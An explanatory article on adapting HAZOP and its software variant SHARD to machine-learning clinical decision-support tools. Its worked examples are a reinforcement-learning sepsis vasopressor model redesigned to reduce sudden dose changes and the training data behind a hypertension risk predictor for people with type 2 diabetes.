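# Applying HAZOP to machine-learning decision-support tools

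## How HAZOP works and what changes when the system gives advice

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a workshop method for finding ways a system could go wrong. A team breaks a design into parts, writes down what each part should do, and uses a short list of prompt words ("no", "more", "late" and so on) to think of ways the part might do something else. The method came out of the process industries in the 1970s, and chemical plants still use it widely. More recently, a few teams have applied it, or a close variant, to machine-learning decision-support tools. A decision-support tool gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who makes the decision, such as a doctor choosing a drug dose or a controller sequencing aircraft. Machine-learning software derives its behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The few published studies are mostly clinical. Using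 AI to carry out a HAZOP, for instance to draft the worksheets, is a separate topic.

### The procedure

The general reference is *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), a guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical and electronic systems. A study needs a trained leader, specialists from several disciplines and, preferably, someone to keep the record. It also needs an accurate description of the design, because the team looks for departures from that description. The team then works through a repeating series of steps.

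1. The team chooses a node, the part of the system that it will examine at one time. A node can be a length of pipe, a signal or a step in a procedure, so the method extends to human actions.
2. It states the node's design intent, meaning what the node should do, and breaks this down into parameters such as flow, temperature or pressure.
3. It combines a parameter with a guideword. "No" negates the intent altogether, "more" and "less" change a quantity, "as well as" adds something unwanted, "part of" leaves something out, "reverse" gives the opposite and "other than" puts something else in its place. Further words cover time and order: "early", "late", "before", "after". A combination that makes sense gives a deviation, a specific way in which the node departs from its intent. "Flow" with "reverse", for example, gives liquid running backwards.
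4. For each deviation the team records possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards.
5. Where the safeguards fall short, it recommends an action, and moves on to the next guideword, parameter or node.

HAZOP produces a table of judgements, which has no probabilities unless someone adds them and can get long. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, examined a robot that helps frail patients stand up. Applying six guidewords to the nine conditions for that single task gave 54 possible deviations. Leaders therefore strike out meaningless combinations beforehand, and teams use the smallest nodes only where the system is complex or the stakes are high.

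### A row for a cooling line and a row for a drug dose

On 19 December 2007 a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a small chemical manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, killing four people. The plant made a petrol additive. The first step gave off heat, which was carried away by city water boiling in a jacket around the reactor. *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the investigation report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), names insufficient cooling as the only credible cause. ioMosaic's *Lessons In Chemical Process Safety* (2023) notes that the CSB found no evidence that the company had ever performed a HAZOP.

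The middle column below is a "no flow" row for that plant, reconstructed from the board's findings. The right-hand column is an illustration for a tool that recommends a dose. Its causes come from a list in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021), drawn up for a tool that advises on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The literal counterpart of "no flow" would be "no recommendation", but a doctor who sees an empty screen can still prescribe, so the column shows the more dangerous case of a wrong recommendation.

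| | Cooling line | Dose recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Node | Water supply to the reactor's cooling jacket | Recommendation on its way from the tool to the doctor |
| Design intent | Enough water reaches the jacket to hold the reaction at a safe temperature | The doctor receives, in time, a dose that suits this patient |
| Parameter and guideword | Flow, "no" | Dose, "incorrect" |
| Causes | Supply valve fails closed; drain valve fails open; mineral scale blocks the pipe | Patient data in the wrong unit; another patient's test results; unsuitable training data |
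| Consequence | Runaway reaction; the reactor bursts | The doctor accepts the dose and the patient receives too much or too little |
| Existing safeguard | A disk that bursts at 400 pounds per square inch to release pressure; backup water on site, but not immediately available to the operator | The doctor's own check |
| Action | Add an independent water supply; lower the disk's setting | Check units on entry; show the patient data behind the dose; block implausible doses |

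The guidewords prompt questions, but the team has to know enough to answer them. T2's chemist had never run a laboratory test above 380°F. When the board repeated the recipe in sealed cells, a second and far more violent reaction began above 390°F. A team that wrote "no flow" in 2004 would have had good reason to ask what happened at higher temperatures, especially since the company's fifth full-scale batch had already run out of control. Someone would still have had to test the recipe at those temperatures to find the answer.

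### SHARD, or HAZOP for information

When engineers began to consider HAZOP for software, they did not know whether words that had grown up around pipes and tanks would mean anything there. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, developed a variant for the purpose: SHARD, short for Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design. Pumfrey took the guidewords from research on how computer systems fail. Each transmission of information counts as a service, and the service can fail in whether it happens, when it happens or what it delivers. That yields five guidewords. (Pumfrey's own word for the last is "value"; Jia and colleagues write "incorrect".)

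| Guideword | Meaning | Example for a dose tool |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The information never arrives | No dose appears |
| Commission | Information arrives when none was due | The tool recommends a drug for a patient who needs none |
| Early | It arrives too soon, by the clock or relative to another event | The dose appears before the latest blood results are in |
| Late | It arrives too late, in either sense | The dose appears after the doctor has prescribed |
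| Incorrect | It arrives with the wrong content | The dose is ten times too high |

HAZOP can be applied to a flow of information as well as a flow of fluid, because it needs only a source, a destination and an intended behaviour between them, and a message has all three. IEC explicitly counts data as a "material". Faults in software also spread largely through what one component passes to the next, much as contamination spreads down a pipe.

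Unlike a pipe, which runs dry when the water stops, a data store may keep its last value when new data stop arriving, and the next component goes on reading it. In one of Pumfrey's examples, an omission upstream becomes a wrong value downstream. One function fails to deliver fresh data, and a later function produces a result that is mathematically correct but no longer matches the world. A tool that advises on doses would fail in this way if it went on using yesterday's blood test, and its screen would look normal.

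Pumfrey at first split wrong values into coarse ones, which the receiver can detect, and subtle ones, which it cannot. Case studies showed that omissions and delays can be just as hard to detect, so Pumfrey gave detection its own column. In SHARD, analysts start with the final outputs and work upstream, so when they reach an internal deviation they already know which output it would spoil. Guidewords can suggest impossible deviations, so the analysts drop any for which they find no plausible cause.

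### What changes when the output is advice

Wrong advice from medical software causes injury through how people respond to it, as when a doctor prescribes a wrong dose and a nurse gives it, or when somebody reads a reassuring result and does nothing. NHS's *Identifying adverse incidents for Software as a Medical Device*, guidance for developers in Britain, treats such indirect harm as the most probable outcome when medical software goes wrong. It gives the example of a skin-cancer app whose user gets an inaccurate result and decides not to consult an expert. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) similarly lists delayed, inappropriate and erroneous information as hazards, and counts a loss of effectiveness as harm alongside injury.

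In a HAZOP, the analysts have to follow each deviation beyond the software and through the steps that come after it, because a HAZOP of the tool alone would have very little to record in the consequence column. The same wrong number may be harmless on a ward where a pharmacist checks every prescription and deadly in a clinic where nobody does. IMDRF regards two otherwise identical products with different intended contexts of use as distinct devices.

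Design intent is a harder problem because, while an engineer can calculate how much water a jacket needs, possibly nobody can state the right dose for a particular patient at a given time. The best treatment for sepsis is still unclear, and the guideword "early" describes a deviation only if there is an agreed right time. Jia and colleagues set that guideword aside for the drug they examined because researchers are still studying whether earlier treatment helps.

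Analysts can define part of the intent by specifying everything around the recommendation. IMDRF suggests that a statement of intended use should cover the medical purpose, the condition, the patients, the users, the setting, the contraindications, and the software's inputs and outputs and how they fit into the clinical workflow. Such a statement establishes who should get a recommendation, from what data and when. Analysts still need a substitute for the intended dose, such as a plausible range, a limit on how fast the dose may change, or agreement with what doctors do now. If they choose agreement with current practice, they will classify a recommendation that improves on practice as a deviation and will not flag a mistake that the tool shares with most doctors.

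In the reactor's worksheet, the bursting disk is a safeguard and a stuck valve is a cause. In the worksheet for a dose tool, the doctor belongs in both columns. The doctor can stop a wrong dose by checking it carefully, but can also let it through by checking carelessly, or reject a dose that was right. These two errors are user deviations, which are departures in what the person does with the output.

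The best-studied source of user deviations is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies of it and distinguishes two errors. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice without verifying it, and an error of omission is failing to act because the aid gave no alert. SHARD uses "omission" and "commission" to describe the message, whereas here they describe the person who receives it. Some researchers separate automation bias from complacency, which means paying less attention to a system that usually works, but Romeo and Conti use the two terms interchangeably.

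Earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti summarise link the bias to mental overload and to advice that is hard to verify. Experience may reduce it without removing it. They also report that a more accurate system can make the bias more likely, because users come to trust it. In a HAZOP, this means a doctor's check may well become less effective as the system proves reliable, whereas a bursting disk works just as well after ten years of reliable cooling. "The doctor reviews the recommendation" is therefore a weak entry in the safeguard column unless the team can also state what the doctor would check it against and how much time the doctor would have. Romeo and Conti conclude that adding an explanation to the output, an obvious action for the team to recommend, often fails to improve decisions and can even strengthen misplaced trust. They see more promise in designs that make users do some verification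 themselves.

### What each kind of evidence can show

In a case-study analysis, researchers take one tool, work through its nodes and publish the rows. This shows that the method can be applied to such a tool and which deviations a particular team found plausible. It doesn't show whether those deviations happen or whether the team missed others. Pumfrey describes SHARD as predictive and warns that it gives no evidence of the safety a system achieves, and Guiochet accepts that no single technique finds every hazard. A second analysis of the same system is about the best check available on paper. In one of Pumfrey's trials, on aircraft software, a team analysed only seven information flows in two days but confirmed a suspected hazard that an earlier analysis had not described.

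Workshop reports add the knowledge of people who do the job, which researchers at a desk may lack. The results depend on who attended and how well they worked together. If a workshop lists no deviation for a step, the step may be safe, or nobody in the room may have seen it fail.

Worksheets from practice are those that a manufacturer or a hospital wrote for a real product. They are good evidence of which safeguards an organisation will accept, but poorer evidence that the safeguards work. The organisation wants to use or sell the tool, and an entry such as "staff will receive training" is no proof that the training helps until somebody measures its effect.

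Analysts can run the model on past cases and count how often a deviation occurs before and after a design change, as Jia and colleagues did for sudden jumps in dose. But the patients in those records received the treatment their own doctors chose, so analysts cannot tell from the counts what a doctor would have done with the tool's advice, or how the patients would then have fared.

Researchers study the first question, what a doctor does with the advice, through simulations in which people work through cases with advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Comparing each reader with and without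 good advice isolates the effect of the advice well. The size of the effect is less likely to hold in practice, because there was no real product and the experimenters chose the error rate. Readers have less reason to look for wrong suggestions when they meet one a year than when three in every ten are wrong.

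## A guideword analysis that changed a sepsis treatment model

The causes in the dose column above come from a study by Jia and colleagues. They took a published model that recommends treatment for sepsis, applied SHARD to the hospital workflow in which doctors would use it, and retrained the model to reduce one of the hazards on their list. They then counted how often that hazard appeared in the model's recommendations before and after retraining. No doctor used the model during the study, so the results are based on the analysis and on old patient records.

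### The model

Sepsis can make blood pressure collapse, a condition called septic shock. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree on how much of each to give. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) trained a model to choose the doses. (The same research group produced the better-known AI Clinician, whose safety Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) later studied in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*.) In reinforcement learning, software learns which actions lead to the highest total reward, usually by trying them out. This model learned instead from MIMIC-III, a public database of American intensive-care records, so it could learn only from treatments that doctors had already chosen.

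Every four hours the model receives the patient's state, a set of 48 numbers including age, vital signs, laboratory results and fluid output. It chooses one of 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. Level 0 means none, and levels 1 to 4 are the quartiles of the non-zero doses in the records. The reward is +15 if the patient survives and −15 if not. Smaller rewards and penalties along the way depend on the SOFA score, which measures organ failure, and on lactate, which rises when tissues run short of oxygen. For example, a one-point rise in SOFA subtracts 0.125, and a change in lactate can add or subtract at most 2. For any state, the model estimates the total future reward of each action, known as its Q-value, and recommends the action with the highest.

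Jia and colleagues first made two adjustments, and Jia, Burden and colleagues had explained the reasons for both in an earlier conference paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2020). They counted deaths within 90 days instead of deaths in hospital, because some dying patients choose to go home. They also removed the feature that recorded how long treatment had lasted, leaving 47 features, since no doctor stops treatment merely because it has gone on for a long time. The team trained the model on 20,938 patients, tuned it on 2,149 and kept 2,160 for testing.

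The reward did not depend on how fast the dose changed, so it did not directly penalize the model for recommending no vasopressor at noon and a near-maximal dose at four o'clock.

### The workflow and its nodes

The team charted sepsis treatment from screening to the nurse giving the drug, and used the activities on the chart as nodes. Jia's doctoral thesis, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (2021), gives the full tables for five of these activities: someone enters the patient's data, the model processes the data, the model recommends a dose, the doctor makes the final decision, and a nurse gives the drug.

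These tables have no column for design intent, so the activity's name has to stand in for it. That works well enough when the nurse administers the vasopressor, because the doctor's order defines what should happen. No such order defines what the model should recommend, so the team had to find a standard later, when they wrote the requirements.

Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and one intensive-care consultant (a senior hospital doctor) carried out the analysis. Jia and colleagues say that such a project needs a human-factors specialist, but the group did not have one. It also had no nurse, although they point out that nurses usually adjust the dose at the bedside.

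In the workflow, the doctor decides on a dose, sees the model's dose, and then makes a final decision. Most advisory systems in hospitals show their recommendation straight away. Jia and colleagues chose the longer workflow so that a later trial could measure how far the model influences doctors, including through automation bias. Jia suggests comparing the doctor's decisions before and after the advice, and counting a "negative consultation" whenever a correct decision becomes an incorrect one. Researchers would need to know the correct dose to do that, and for sepsis they often don't. It would be easier to count how often a doctor who had planned a gradual change switched to a sharp one after seeing the model's dose.

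The extra step might also protect patients, since a doctor who has already chosen a dose can compare it with the model's advice. But the team meant the step to be temporary. They write that once people trusted the model, the hospital could drop the doctor's initial dose and use the model like any other advisory system. That would remove the comparison just when users, according to the evidence Romeo and Conti review, become more likely to accept a reliable system's mistakes.

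### Six hazards, and a guideword left out

The published analysis covers vasopressors only. The team applied the SHARD guidewords to the end of the workflow, where the patient receives the drug, and arrived at six hazards:

- Omission: the patient receives no vasopressor.
- Commission: the patient receives a vasopressor unnecessarily.
- Incorrect: the patient receives the wrong vasopressor.
- Incorrect: the patient receives the wrong dose.
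- Incorrect: the dose changes suddenly from one administration to the next.
- Late: the patient receives the vasopressor after a delay.

The sudden change is the least obvious of these, because each dose can look acceptable by itself. Doctors normally change the dose gradually. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a change in dose affects the patient almost at once. A sharp drop can make blood pressure fall dangerously, and a sharp rise can push it too high or disturb the heart rhythm. SHARD has no guideword for comparing successive values, so finding this hazard under "incorrect" probably took someone who knew how doctors adjust the drug.

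"Early" is missing from the list because of the dispute, mentioned above, over whether to start treatment sooner, which has since narrowed. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of starting vasopressors before the first round of fluids was complete. The studies defined "early" as anything from 25 minutes to three hours. Neither of the two randomised trials found an advantage on its main outcome, and the review found no sign of extra harm. International guidelines from 2026 suggest giving fluids first and adding vasopressors if blood pressure stays low, with exceptions for unstable patients, though the evidence for this is of very low certainty. A team repeating the analysis could take that recommendation as a provisional intent and examine "early" against it.

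The clinical dispute is about when the patient should get the drug, but Jia's tables mark "early" as not applicable for every activity, including the model's recommendation. As a result, they omit two ways a recommendation could reach the doctor too early, whatever the right time for the drug. It might appear before the latest blood results are in, or before the doctor has decided on a dose, which would break the order the team had chosen for this workflow.

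### Working backwards from a sudden change of dose

For each hazard, the team started with the nurse giving the drug and worked backward through the earlier activities. At each activity, they asked what could go wrong during it and what errors could carry over from the previous one. If the patient receives no vasopressor, for example, the nurse may have been too busy to give it, or the doctor may never have issued a dose.

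A deviation can change type before it reaches the patient. If someone enters text where the software requires a number, that incorrect input can crash the processing step. No recommendation then appears, which is an omission. The doctor, waiting for the model, decides late, and the patient gets the drug late. Readers can follow each of these links from table to table in Jia's thesis.

For the sudden change of dose, Jia and colleagues list 19 causes.

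| Where the cause arises | Causes |
|---|---|
| Administration | 1. Kinked line. 2. Pump failure. 3. Line not connected to the patient. 4. Drug never added to the bag or syringe. 5. Nurse prepares the wrong dose. 6. Nurse adjusts the dose inappropriately. |
| Final decision | 7. Doctor does not check the current dose. 8. Doctor's own initial dose is a sharp change, and the doctor keeps to it. 9. Model recommends a sharp change and the doctor accepts it, for instance through automation bias. |
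| Model | 10. State lacks features that matter. 11. Reward is too coarse. 12. Cost function, the formula that training minimises, is unsuitable. 13. Training settings are poorly tuned. 14. Training data are unsuitable. |
| Input data | 15. Corrupted data. 16. Another patient's data entered. 17. Wrong values entered, for instance in the wrong unit. 18. Another patient's test results received. 19. Incorrect test results received. |

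Only five of the 19 items on the list concern how engineers built the model, and the first eight could happen in a hospital that had no model. Engineers who tested only the software would have had no reason to write down most of the list.

The thesis lists 21 causes for the same hazard because Jia treats a sudden drop and a sudden rise separately there. Merging them removed two duplicates but hid the fact that the kinked line, the failed pump, the disconnected line and the missing drug appear in the thesis only as causes of a drop. The injuries also differ, since a drop can lead to kidney failure or a heart attack, while a rise can lead to fluid in the lungs or raised pressure inside the skull. The team gave both the same severity, "major/considerable" on an NHS scale, and later counted them together, so their figures do not show which of the two the model recommended more often.

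### The doctor who accepts a sharp change

Cause 9 occurs only if the model recommends a sharp change, through one of causes 10 to 14, and the doctor accepts it. Jia's table for the doctor's final decision lists automation bias three times, as a reason for accepting a wrong dose, a sharp drop and a sharp rise. The wording is nearly identical each time. None of the entries gives the circumstances that would make acceptance likely, such as a busy night or an unfamiliar patient, so a reader gets little idea of what to change.

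Cause 7, the doctor who does not check the current dose, should be closer to cause 9 than it is in the table. A doctor who sees only the recommended dose may judge it high but reasonable for a very sick patient, and cannot tell that it is a sharp change without knowing what the patient is receiving now. Such a doctor could accept the advice even after thinking about it carefully.

The analysis largely omits the opposite user deviation, in which the doctor rejects correct advice. The closest example is cause 8, in which the doctor initially chooses a sharp change in dose and goes through with it after seeing the model's dose. If the model recommended a gradual change, the doctor ignored good advice. The team marked this cause "not considered" because they had confined the study to the model's side of the workflow, so their analysis leaves out harm that the tool might fail to prevent.

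For the doctor's decision, the table's design recommendations column contains notes on scope but no action against automation bias. The team's main response was to make the model recommend fewer sharp changes. This is sensible because it gives doctors fewer such recommendations to accept, but how much it helps depends on how often they accept the ones that remain.

### From causes to requirements

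To write requirements, the team looked at the point where the model's output passes to the doctor and defined the failure there as the model recommending a sharp change in dose. R0 addresses that failure directly, and R1 to R5 each address one of its causes inside the model.

| | Requirement | Cause | How the team met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Sudden changes in the recommended dose are close to clinician practice | The failure itself | Counted changes in the test data |
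| R1 | The state has sufficient features to allow control of sudden changes | 10 | Used 47 features; later added the change in dose |
| R2 | An appropriate reward function recognises the desired clinical outcome | 11 | Used 90-day survival, SOFA and lactate |
| R3 | An appropriate cost function penalises hazardous behaviour | 12 | Kept the published function; later added a penalty |
| R4 | Developers optimise the training settings on the validation data | 13 | Tuned the settings by hand |
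| R5 | Recognised criteria define which patients to include | 14 | Used Sepsis-3, an international definition |

R0 is the closest the study comes to a design intent for the model, and it takes current practice as the standard. That standard is odd for a model meant to find better treatment than doctors now give, but the team applied it only to the speed of change, where they had clinical reasons to think doctors were right. Those doctors worked in American hospitals, whereas the workflow draws largely on British protocols.

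The other five requirements describe how to build the model, but they use words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient", so the builders have to judge for themselves whether they have complied. Jia and colleagues matched each of the five to something in their first version, so it nominally met them all. They added that they would still have to test R0 after training, and when they did, the model failed it badly.

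R5 is meant to address unsuitable training data, but it only defines who counts as having sepsis. A model can satisfy R5 and still perform poorly on the sickest patients because its training data contains few of them. Raghu and colleagues had warned of this problem in their own model. It performed poorly on patients with a SOFA score above 15, and they suggested that doctors might do better not to rely on it for this group. These are also the patients for whom doctors most often prescribe vasopressors.

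### The redesign

In the test data, 756 of the 2,160 patients had at least one point at which the first version would have jumped between no vasopressor and the highest level, in one direction or the other. The team responded with two changes. They added a feature to the state, the change in dose relative to the previous step, because the existing features described the patient's current condition and not the path to it. They also added a penalty to the cost function:

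L(θ) = E[(T − Q(s, a; θ))²] + λ₁ max(|Q(s, a; θ)| − 20, 0) + λ₂ max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

Training adjusts the neural network's weights, θ, to minimize L. Q(s, a; θ) is the estimated total future reward of taking action a in state s. T, the target for that estimate, combines the reward that followed in the records with the estimated value of the next state, and E is the average over the records. The second term comes from the original model and penalizes estimates above 20 or below −20. In the third term, which is new, V is the recommended vasopressor dose minus the dose in the previous step, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (mcg/kg/min). This term is zero unless the dose changes by more than 0.75 in either direction. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty.

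As printed, the new term in the formula gives the training program no guidance. The recommended dose is the one belonging to the action with the highest Q-value, a choice written as "argmax". To train the neural network, the program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter L, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers L. A tiny change almost never alters which action has the highest Q-value, so V stays exactly the same and the slope of the new term is zero.

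A programmer can get round this, for example by adding the penalty to the Q-value of the offending action. Jia and colleagues may have done something similar, since they describe their term as penalising the Q-values. They refer readers to their conference paper for the implementation, but that paper contains the same formula and no explanation of how the training handled it. If the program followed the formula literally, the improvement must have come from the new feature or from ordinary variation between training runs. The team made both changes together and reported one result for each version, so the figures don't separate the effects of the two changes.

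It is also hard to tell how much the guidewords contributed. The conference paper, published a year before the full study, describes the same hazard, the same two changes and almost the same counts, but does not mention SHARD. Perhaps the team had already done the analysis and left it out. Or perhaps the consultant knew from the start that sudden changes were dangerous, and the team used SHARD afterwards to set out that knowledge. In that case, the study is weaker evidence that guidewords find hazards experts would otherwise miss, though the tables would still have helped to connect a fault in the model with the nurse, the pump and the patient.

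### Before and after

The table combines the counts of large dose changes with two other measures from the conference paper: how much of the time each policy gave or recommended a vasopressor, and an estimate of the reward it would earn. A policy here is a rule for choosing doses, and the clinicians' policy is what the records show they did.

| Policy | Patients with a change above 0.75 mcg/kg/min | Share of 2,160 patients | Time on vasopressors | Estimated reward |
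|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% | 15% | 7.16 |
| Original model | 756 | 35% | 38% | 10.9 |
| Modified model | 170 | 8% | 24% | 8.07 |

(The conference paper has 57 patients for the clinicians instead of 60, a difference too small to affect the comparison.)

The redesign reduced the number of affected patients by 77.5%, and Jia and colleagues consider R0 met. But R0 contains no number, so nobody had decided in advance how close to clinician practice was close enough, and the modified model's rate of 8% is still nearly three times the clinicians' 3%. In the thesis, Jia describes the aim of the redesign as bringing the rate "closer" to the clinicians' rate, which any reduction would do. The team could have made R0 a real test by adding a limit before retraining. The modified model would have exceeded a limit of, for example, one and a half times the clinicians' rate.

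The choice of 0.75 as the threshold also matters a good deal. The team represented each vasopressor level by its median dose, as follows.

| Vasopressor level | Median dose (mcg/kg/min) | Doses it covers | Size of a jump to level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 0.786 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.002 to 0.079 | 0.746 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.08 to 0.2 | 0.651 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.201 to 0.449 | 0.516 |
| 4 | 0.786 | 0.45 to 1.005 | – |

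Of the ten possible pairs of the five dose levels, only levels 0 and 4 are more than 0.75 apart. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, so it falls into the "small-medium" category, which also includes no change at all. So does a jump from 0.27 to 0.786, although Jia and colleagues note that doctors usually regard anything over 0.5 as a high dose. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) describes a hospital whose protocol adds a second vasopressor once norepinephrine reaches 0.25, a third of the 0.75 threshold.

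Because the penalty uses the same threshold, a model could avoid it by recommending a token dose of 0.04 for one step before moving to the top level. This is probably not the main reason for the improvement, since the conference paper plots the largest change for each patient, and Jia and colleagues describe the modified model's recommendations as much smoother overall. A count for each of the ten pairs would have shown whether it was.

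"Sudden" is also loosely defined in these figures. Each step lasts four hours and is assigned the highest dose given in that time. A nurse who raised the dose gradually over three hours could therefore have put a patient among the clinicians' 60, while a sharp drop that the nurse corrected within the same step would not show up. Jia accepts that no single step length is right, and says that four hours allowed direct comparison with the original model. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours because of concerns that four-hour steps distort the course of the illness. *Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, which proposes continuous doses, blames coarse dose levels for problems in training and evaluation.

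The count also appears to compare each recommendation with the model's previous one. A doctor on a ward would care about the change from the dose the pump is already delivering, which would be different if the doctor had rejected the last recommendation. The count can therefore show how erratic the model's advice was, but not how much any patient's dose would have changed.

The team listed unnecessary vasopressor use as a hazard but did not test it. Even after the redesign, the model recommended vasopressors 24% of the time, compared with 15% for clinicians. In the conference paper, Jia and colleagues take this as consistent with the idea that sepsis patients might benefit from more of the drug. An analyst using the worksheet could equally take it as a sign of commission. Without an agreed intent for when a patient needs the drug, the difference is consistent with either reading.

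The redesign lowered the treatment model's estimated reward. To calculate the reward, the team fitted a mathematical model of how patients' conditions change and used it to predict the results of following each policy. The original treatment model scored 3.74 points above the clinicians and the modified one 0.91 points above, so about three quarters of the apparent advantage disappeared. Raghu and colleagues had cautioned that their own, similar estimates might be unreliable. But if the team's estimates are roughly right, the safety requirement removed most of the reason for using the model.

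Some sharp changes remained because the penalty only discourages them. A rule that held back any model output too far from the current dose would have brought the count to zero, but it would have needed its own rows in the worksheet. Someone would have to decide what the doctor sees when a recommendation is held back, and what should happen when a patient needs a sharp change, as the clinicians apparently judged in some of their 60 cases.

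### Bow-ties and the safety case

Jia and colleagues combined the causes and safeguards in two linked bow-tie diagrams. A bow-tie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, causes on the left, consequences on the right, and barriers on the lines between them. In one diagram, the event is the model recommending a sharp change. Causes 10 to 14 lead to it through barriers such as data preparation, design and evaluation. In the other, the event is a sudden change reaching the patient. The model's recommendation is one of several causes, as is the kinked line, and the safeguards include the pump's alarm and nurses who go back to the doctor if they are worried. A reviewer can compare the diagrams with the list of 19 causes to check whether the team has left any out.

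To help the doctor make the final decision, the team added a barrier they call interpretability. They trained a simpler model to predict whether the policy would recommend any vasopressor, then scrambled one feature's values at a time to see how much worse its predictions became. The SOFA score mattered most, blood pressure and white blood cell count also ranked high, and gender hardly mattered. This is some reassurance that the policy relies on sensible information.

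The ranking is almost no help to a doctor about to accept a sharp change in dose. The simpler model puts doses of 0.04 and 0.786 in the same class, so the ranking cannot show a dangerous jump between them. It also describes the whole dataset rather than the individual patient. A screen that showed the current and recommended doses side by side, with the difference marked, would address the hazard directly and help a doctor who had not checked the current dose. Simulations could test whether doctors would act on it.

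The safety case is a tree of claims. The top claim is that the hospital controls the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. The claims below it divide this by treatment, then hazard, then barrier, down to the evidence. Most of the tree is unfinished, and the team marks this on the diagram. It has no argument yet for fluids or for the other five vasopressor hazards.

The argument about sudden changes relies on six barriers. In the 2021 article, the claims about design and data cover R1 to R5. The article has no separate claim for R0, the requirement that the first version had failed, and uses the dose counts to support a general claim about evaluation. Jia corrected this in the thesis by adding a claim for R0 and using the counts as evidence for it.

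Of all the barriers, the doctor has the least evidence behind it. The safety case includes a claim about clinicians and their training, but the team did not measure how often doctors notice a sharp change, with or without training. Jia presents the analysis as a way to reduce risk before a clinical pilot, not as a replacement for one. In a pilot, researchers could compare each doctor's initial dose with the final one to see how often cause 9 occurs.

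## A guideword analysis of the data behind a hypertension risk predictor

Unsuitable training data was one of the 19 causes in the sepsis study. Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues (2023) focused on this cause in *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety*. They applied HAZOP guidewords to the data behind a tool that predicts hypertension, or high blood pressure, in people with type 2 diabetes. Two of the four authors, Lawton and Habli, had also worked on the sepsis study. The team calls its method a "hazops style analysis" and published a six-row extract from the worksheet. They did not test whether any of their mitigations reduced wrong predictions.

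### The tool and its two hazards

The tool uses a patient's most recent data to predict whether they are at high or low risk of hypertension, for example in the next six months, and shows the clinician the prediction with an explanation. Its design intent is to give an independent prediction that helps the clinician decide whether to intervene. The tool does not recommend treatment, so the clinician, who also talks with the patient, decides whether to treat and chooses any drug.

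The team identified two hazards. In a false positive, the tool wrongly puts a patient in the high-risk group, and the patient may take drugs with side effects ranging from dizziness to angio-oedema, a dangerous swelling. In a false negative, the tool wrongly puts a patient in the low-risk group, nobody treats the condition, and the patient may have a heart attack or stroke. *The impact of training data shortfalls on diabetes comorbidity predictor*, a set of seminar slides on the same project by Ryan, Ozturk and colleagues, rates the false positive as severe and the false negative as catastrophic. The team did not estimate how likely either hazard was, because the tool's reliability varies from patient to patient. Instead, they looked for ways to reduce the risk at each stage of development and use.

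The safety paper gives no performance figures, but *Predicting Progression of Type 2 Diabetes Using Primary Care Data* (Ozturk, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) reports some for an early version of the model. That version combined four machine-learning methods and was right for 95.25% of patients. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.22. One of the four methods was right for 95.04% of patients but had a kappa of zero. When 95% of patients belong to one group, a model can get that result by giving every patient the same answer. Neither paper reports false positives and false negatives separately, so readers can infer very little about the two hazards from the accuracy figure.

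The definition of "high risk" is also questionable. Ozturk and colleagues applied the label to patients whose average readings over seven days were above 140 mmHg systolic and 90 mmHg diastolic, which are about the levels doctors use to diagnose hypertension. The researchers do not say whether these readings were taken later than the rest of the patient's data. If they were not, the model learned to recognise people who already had the condition.

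### Training data as the node

Here the node is the flow of data into training, whereas each node in the sepsis study was a hospital activity. The analysis examines one feature at a time, where a feature is one type of entry in the records, such as a blood test or a body measurement. Ryan Conmy and colleagues wanted to start with faults in the data and follow them forward to the patient. They chose the ordinary HAZOP guidewords over SHARD because they were interested in quantities of data, and earlier work had found SHARD better suited to single values.

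The records came from Connected Bradford, a database of health records from the Bradford area in England. The training set had over 42,000 rows and over 14,000 features, and for a typical feature more than half the values were missing. Nobody could write worksheet rows for 14,000 features, so the team reduced them before the analysis:

1. They kept the 20 most frequently recorded features related to type 2 diabetes.
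2. They filled the gaps by bag imputation, which uses machine learning to predict each missing value from the other data.
3. They trained the model and ranked the features by their influence on its predictions.
4. They checked that the ranking was medically plausible and started the guideword analysis with the top feature, body mass index (BMI).

The team therefore had to train the model before they could analyse its input data. They acknowledge that a larger set of features might have revealed patterns that the 20 did not. Selecting features by frequency also favours routine measurements over tests that doctors order only when they suspect something, and those tests may be the most informative for a sick patient.

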